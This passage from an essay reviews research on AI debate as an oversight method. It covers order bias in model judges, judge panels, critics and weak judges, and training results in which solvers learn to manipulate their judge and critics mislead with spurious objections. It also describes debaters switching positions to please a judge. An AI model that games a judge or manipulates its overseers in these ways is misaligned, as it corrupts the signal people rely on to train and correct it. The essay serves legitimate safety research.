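Carro and colleagues showed each debate in two orders, with the argument for the true statement either first or second. The small open models were much more accurate when that argument came first. With no assigned belief, Llama was right 83 percent of the time when it came first and 42 percent when it came second. Gemma's figures were 68 and 27 percent. Both models therefore chose the first argument in about 70 percent of debates.

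This accounts for most of the small models' losses. With the system prompt, judges with the true belief improved on their first answers when the true argument came first and got much worse when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order.

The small models therefore showed a primacy effect, unlike the people in the 1972 study of order, but this can also change with the format. In an earlier study, Carro and colleagues found that model judges favoured the second speaker when that speaker could reply to the first within the same round. In the later debates, neither debater could see what the other was writing in the same round. Averaging over both orders makes the comparison between true and false statements fair, but a judge that strongly prefers the first argument will still often get the answer wrong in a single debate.

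Larger models don't entirely avoid the problem. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked eight models to choose the better of two answers, then swapped the order. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, changed its verdict 32 percent of the time. Four models from MiniMax did so 12 to 15 percent of the time. Across the eight models, more accurate judges changed their verdicts less often. The models compared finished answers, so the rates may differ for debates.

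A preference for the first option can also come from the software that processes the judge's verdicts. In another of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for option A and did not record how often this happened.

### Panels of models

Several judges might correct each other's errors where a single judge is unreliable. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven judges, split two to one or four to three. Most panels consisted only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

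A majority vote among three copies was correct 50.5 percent of the time before the debate and 53.8 percent after it. The gain was not significant, and seven copies did no better. When two of the three judges had the true belief, the panel was right 95 percent of the time after the debate. When two had the false belief, it was right 12 percent of the time, the same as before the debate.

Copies of one model may share mistakes even when nobody has given them a belief. Yang and colleagues had each model judge a question several times and took the majority vote. The smallest model was right 46 percent of the time with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48 percent with five. Its errors were almost perfectly correlated, so the extra votes added very little information.

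Discussion had roughly the same effect as consultancy. In panels of three copies of the model, the debate widened the gap between judges with true beliefs and those with false beliefs from 80 to 93 points, and discussion then narrowed it to 69. Overall accuracy stayed at about 50 percent. Judges in the minority switched sides 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those in the majority. When the researchers required agreement, 54 percent of minority judges switched, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent.

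Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may have been more persuasive in these discussions, because judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (26 versus 18 percent). But the difference wasn't significant, and it reversed in panels that mixed different models. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. Those judges also had different personas, so we can't tell whether the mix of models or the mix of personas helped.

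### Personas copied from real judges

Rahman and colleagues got much better results from model judges that were assigned beliefs. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 views of each person in their human study, and had it judge debates about the same kind of claim. These persona judges were right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3 percent when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona reached 69.8 percent, almost the same as the human judges.

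The judge's bias was tied much more closely to the question in Carro and colleagues' study than in the COVID-19 study. Their judge's false general belief practically implied the false answer, whereas doubting that masks work doesn't readily suggest an answer to whether men develop more antibodies than women. The debaters in the COVID-19 study could also cite web pages that the judge couldn't read, so they could give the judge more new information.

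It is less clear why a persona would make GPT-4o more accurate than it is by default. The persona doesn't seem to have made it judge more like the person it was copying. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges 66 percent of the time with a persona and 68 percent without one. Some agreement is expected even if the judges' mistakes are unrelated, because both are usually right. The persona judges were right 78 percent of the time and the humans 70 percent, so they would be expected to agree in about 61 percent of cases. GPT-4o without a persona was right 70 percent of the time, which lowers the expected agreement to 58 percent. By that standard, adding the persona reduced the resemblance, from 10 points above the expected figure to 5.

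In consultancy, the persona did raise agreement, from 52 to 65 percent, so the personas may partly reflect how people respond to a single adviser. But the 78.5 percent figure is weak evidence of how a biased person judges a debate, and it doesn't show whether the sceptical and mainstream personas ended up closer together.

### When a weak judge gains from debate

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps more when it supplies information the judge lacks than when the judge has to revise a belief. Their model judges mostly had the facts already, and were wrong because the researchers had told them to be. In the earlier reading tasks, only the debaters could see the passage, so a model judge started near chance accuracy and had much more to learn.

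A judge can also have all the relevant information but lack the ability to assess it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested such judges. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A second copy of the stronger model, the critic, then said whether it agreed. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic.

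The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. They also reviewed correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had checked the solution instead of summarizing what the speakers said.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge checked: no critic (%) | Judge checked: with critic (%) |
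|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

The first three gains were significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. With only five pairs, we can't tell whether the gains depended on the critic's advantage, the judge's own checking, or the models' general ability.

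They help explain why the small open models in Carro and colleagues' study did badly as judges even though the debaters knew far more than they did. A judge who can't check an argument has to choose between two speakers on some other basis, such as which one came first. Similarly, the 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge could see the same material as the debaters but was much weaker than they were.

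The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could agree with the solution, so it was less like an opposed advocate than a second expert whom the court asks to review the first one's report. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A second speaker that also defended a solution of its own didn't help much either, at least on the programming problems. For these tasks, an independent check of the solution seems to matter more than an argument between opposed sides.

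Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. This matters if a developer uses the verdicts as a *reward*, the score a model is trained to increase. A judge who accepts wrong solutions rewards the model for producing them. Over many rounds of training, the model can learn to write wrong answers that this judge accepts, which is called reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents a model from learning to exploit its judge. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. The judge stayed the same throughout. Without a critic, its verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were right, and the model's accuracy fell after an early peak. With a critic that received more reward when the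 judge rejected the solution, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer and accuracy held up.

Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7 percent compared with 72.6 percent without it. Training with the real answer key reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. But the researchers had to limit the length of the critiques, because otherwise the critic learned to win almost every time.

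## Debaters who adapt their arguments to the judge

The advocates in the 1972 experiment read out fixed statements, twenty-five on each side, so they could not adapt their arguments to the students' reactions. AI debaters write their own arguments, and a developer can train them by rewarding arguments that win. If one debater becomes better than the other at persuading the judge, the two sides no longer balance each other.

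Suppose a judge starts with a leaning of 2 towards guilt and gives each advocate's case a weight of 5. The two cases cancel out, and she ends at 2. If the prosecutor learns which phrasing impresses her, so that his case counts for 8, she ends at 5. If the defence learns this too and its case also counts for 8, she returns to 2.

Training both debaters equally doesn't guarantee them equal influence, because only one side can use the judge's bias. If the judge expects guilt, the prosecutor can appeal to that expectation, while the defence has nothing similar. Training could therefore strengthen the bias that hearing both sides was supposed to reduce.

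### Slanted arguments about detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested how far a change in rhetoric can move human judges. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. Both models had to keep to the facts of the story.

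For each story, the researchers produced one ordinary debate and sixteen slanted ones, for a total of 68 debates. Each slanted debate used one of four devices: anchoring on an early impression, faulty logic, jargon or sheer length. The slant favored the right side in half of these debates and the wrong side in the other half, so they could separate its effect from the strength of the true case.

Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the slanted side, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The first speaker's suspect was chosen by 67 percent of judges when that speaker had the slant and by 50 percent when the second speaker had it. The 8.6 points is about half of that gap because it measures the shift from a debate with no slant. Moving the slant from the speaker who is right to the one who is wrong would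 therefore lower accuracy by about 17 points.

The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant on its own, because only about 75 people judged each device. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so judges may have been responding to that rather than to the length.

Liu and colleagues had tested every slanted debate on six language models before using it. They kept a debate only if the slant moved at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, and they rewrote the debates that failed. The result therefore applies to slants that had already worked on at least one model, and an average slanted argument would probably have less effect. But training also selects arguments that work, over many more attempts, so the screened debates may be a fair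 guide to what trained debaters would write.

Every participant judged a debate, and none read a slanted argument from a single speaker, so we can't tell from the study whether debate leaves judges more or less exposed to rhetoric than consultancy does. The opponent also had no real chance to object to the slant. The researchers rewrote only the slanted side's turns, so the rebuttals answered the original wording, which the judge never saw. The paper nevertheless concludes that rhetoric can sway people "even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond".

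The cases were also hard, and judges did little better than chance overall. A slant should matter most in close cases like these, as the expectation of guilt did in 1972. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 percent when the accuser spoke second. This difference looks like the primacy effect that some mock jurors show. However, each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier.

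### When the debater knows the judge's outlook

A debater that may choose its position can also adapt by changing sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied this with four language models and 145 questions that have no factual answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They established each model's view by asking it repeatedly and in different words, and dropped any question on which a model was inconsistent. They then told the model about a judge who would probably disagree with it, and asked it to choose which answer to defend. For example, a model that put duty ahead of revenge might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes.

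All four models often switched to the answer the judge seemed to favour, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched less often when they expected an opponent (debate) than when they expected to argue alone (consultancy), while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o switched more often in debate.

The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received the description and was told to be objective. The study therefore shows that debaters will try to please a judge, but not that doing so wins them more debates. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment with persona judges, telling the debaters about the persona barely changed accuracy, although those debaters had not been trained to exploit the information.

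The models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but their other results suggest a different explanation. On average, the judge gave the same answer to a question in about 85 percent of repeated debates, so it probably had firm views already. If it shared the debaters' views, as seems likely on questions such as whether a judge should take a bribe, a debater arguing sincerely was often telling the judge what it already believed.

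The quality of the arguments supports the same conclusion. When a version of GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, without knowing which one the model agreed with, it rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. Lawyers tend to come to believe the side they are assigned, but these models could evidently argue well for positions they had rejected. Because the questions had no right answers, the study can't show whether sincere debaters lead a judge to the truth.

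The judge also strongly preferred the second speaker when that speaker could reply within the same round. Each pair of models held 290 such debates. By chance alone, the second speaker would usually win between 128 and 162 of them. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more than 162.

### Training debaters to win

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. After each debate, training makes the winner's behaviour more likely. The reward depends on the verdict, so a debater gains as much from a judge's mistake in its favour as from a good argument.

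A judge's mistakes do more damage if they follow a pattern. Suppose a judge gets one verdict in five wrong. If her errors are random, the truthful side still wins 80 percent of debates, and training favours honesty. If they all come from one weakness, a debater that learns to exploit it can win with a false answer much more than 20 percent of the time.

Researchers call this *judge hacking*. Voudouris, Witte and Akata called for solutions in June 2026. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of that call, systematic errors by the judge could allow dishonest debaters to win, and diverse juries might reduce the risk. A jury can reduce the risk only if its members have different weaknesses, and copies of one model probably don't.

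In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions, and judge accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points. An earlier attempt by another researcher had found no significant increase.

In 2026, Wells and colleagues ran a mathematics experiment similar to the one by Kenton and colleagues, who report that the solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. The solutions may have improved because a correct one was still more likely than a wrong one to survive the critic's objections.

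Kenton and colleagues, who had to limit the length of their own critiques, think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

Their reward scheme helps explain why. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured it, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic lost reward whenever it helped the judge to accept a correct answer. The critic often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to be an honest broker.

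The incentives could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it eventually ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is encouraging, but an instruction to mislead is easier to remove than a tendency to deceive that a model has learned in training.

Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge directly. By 30 percent of the way through training, one form of manipulation appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

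A solver's ability to manipulate the judge may carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Solvers trained on the judge's verdicts kept most of their reward on new problems, while a solver trained with the answer key lost much more. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a solver can exploit a weakness in the judge on nearly every question, but a mathematical skill helps with only some.

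None of these training experiments gave the judge a leaning beforehand. They show that debaters can learn to exploit a judge's general weaknesses, but not whether debaters would learn to exploit a particular judge's existing beliefs.

### Whether an opponent can expose a slant

An opponent who wants to win has a good reason to tell the judge when the other side is misleading her. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* sets out the assumption behind the hope that opponents will expose misleading arguments. An AI system trained only to criticize proposals might learn to talk people out of almost anything. But if every bad argument has a flaw that someone can explain, another system can be trained to explain it. The same must be true of bad explanations, and so on at every level.

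*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) develops a formal debate protocol. One debater, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and her opponent, Bob, looks for a flawed one to show the judge. Alice can always win by being honest if the original claim is correct. If it is incorrect, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the protocol, whatever Alice does. An earlier protocol guaranteed only that Bob had some winning strategy, which could depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways.

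The new guarantee makes the flaw much easier to find, but the judge must still recognize it, and a judge with a systematic weakness may not.

Some experiments suggest that a reply from the other side helps. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the solver did not develop the same manipulative behaviour when it faced a critic, although it still took shortcuts. The researchers also tried a weaker judge that could not reason before answering and had to respond in fewer than fifty words. The critic often made false claims about the solutions, and this judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and the solutions more accurate, even though the solver's replies became more manipulative.

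Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested opponents in 2026 without training any models. They had a model write 50 solutions to each problem and imitated training by favouring the ones the judge liked. In one version, they drew ten solutions at random and kept the judge's favourite of the ten. The solution the judge liked best of all 50 then had about an 18 percent chance of being selected, compared with 2 percent in a single draw.

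On programming problems, this selection made the solver win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a critic's reply lowered the solver's win rate and raised its accuracy, so the critic seemed to expose errors that the judge missed. Selecting the critiques that hurt the solver most, as training would, made no measurable difference. A further round, in which the solver answered the critic, raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

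The main tests used only 28 problems, so Arcadia Alignment could easily have missed a modest benefit from a better critic. The method also chooses among answers to one problem at a time, so it can't show what happens when a debater learns a trick that works on every problem.

Two further tests by Kenton and colleagues, who used the answer key to train critics, provide the strongest evidence against relying on an opponent. A critic rewarded for telling right solutions from wrong ones learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. An opponent may therefore detect a wrong argument and still fail to convince the judge that it is wrong. A strict length limit makes convincing the judge harder, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, but a critic with unlimited space may use the extra words to mislead.

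The evidence from human judges is only suggestive. In the detective study, the 88 participants who correctly identified the slanted side chose that side's suspect 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. People may resist a slant once they notice it, in which case an opponent should point it out. However, Liu and colleagues asked about the slant after the verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more likely to call it biased.

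Two extra groups of judges would help settle this. One would read the slanted argument with a reply from an opponent who had seen it and could object, and the other would read the slanted argument alone. If the slant moved verdicts less in the first group than in the existing debates, the objection would have helped. The second group would show whether debate is safer than listening to one speaker.
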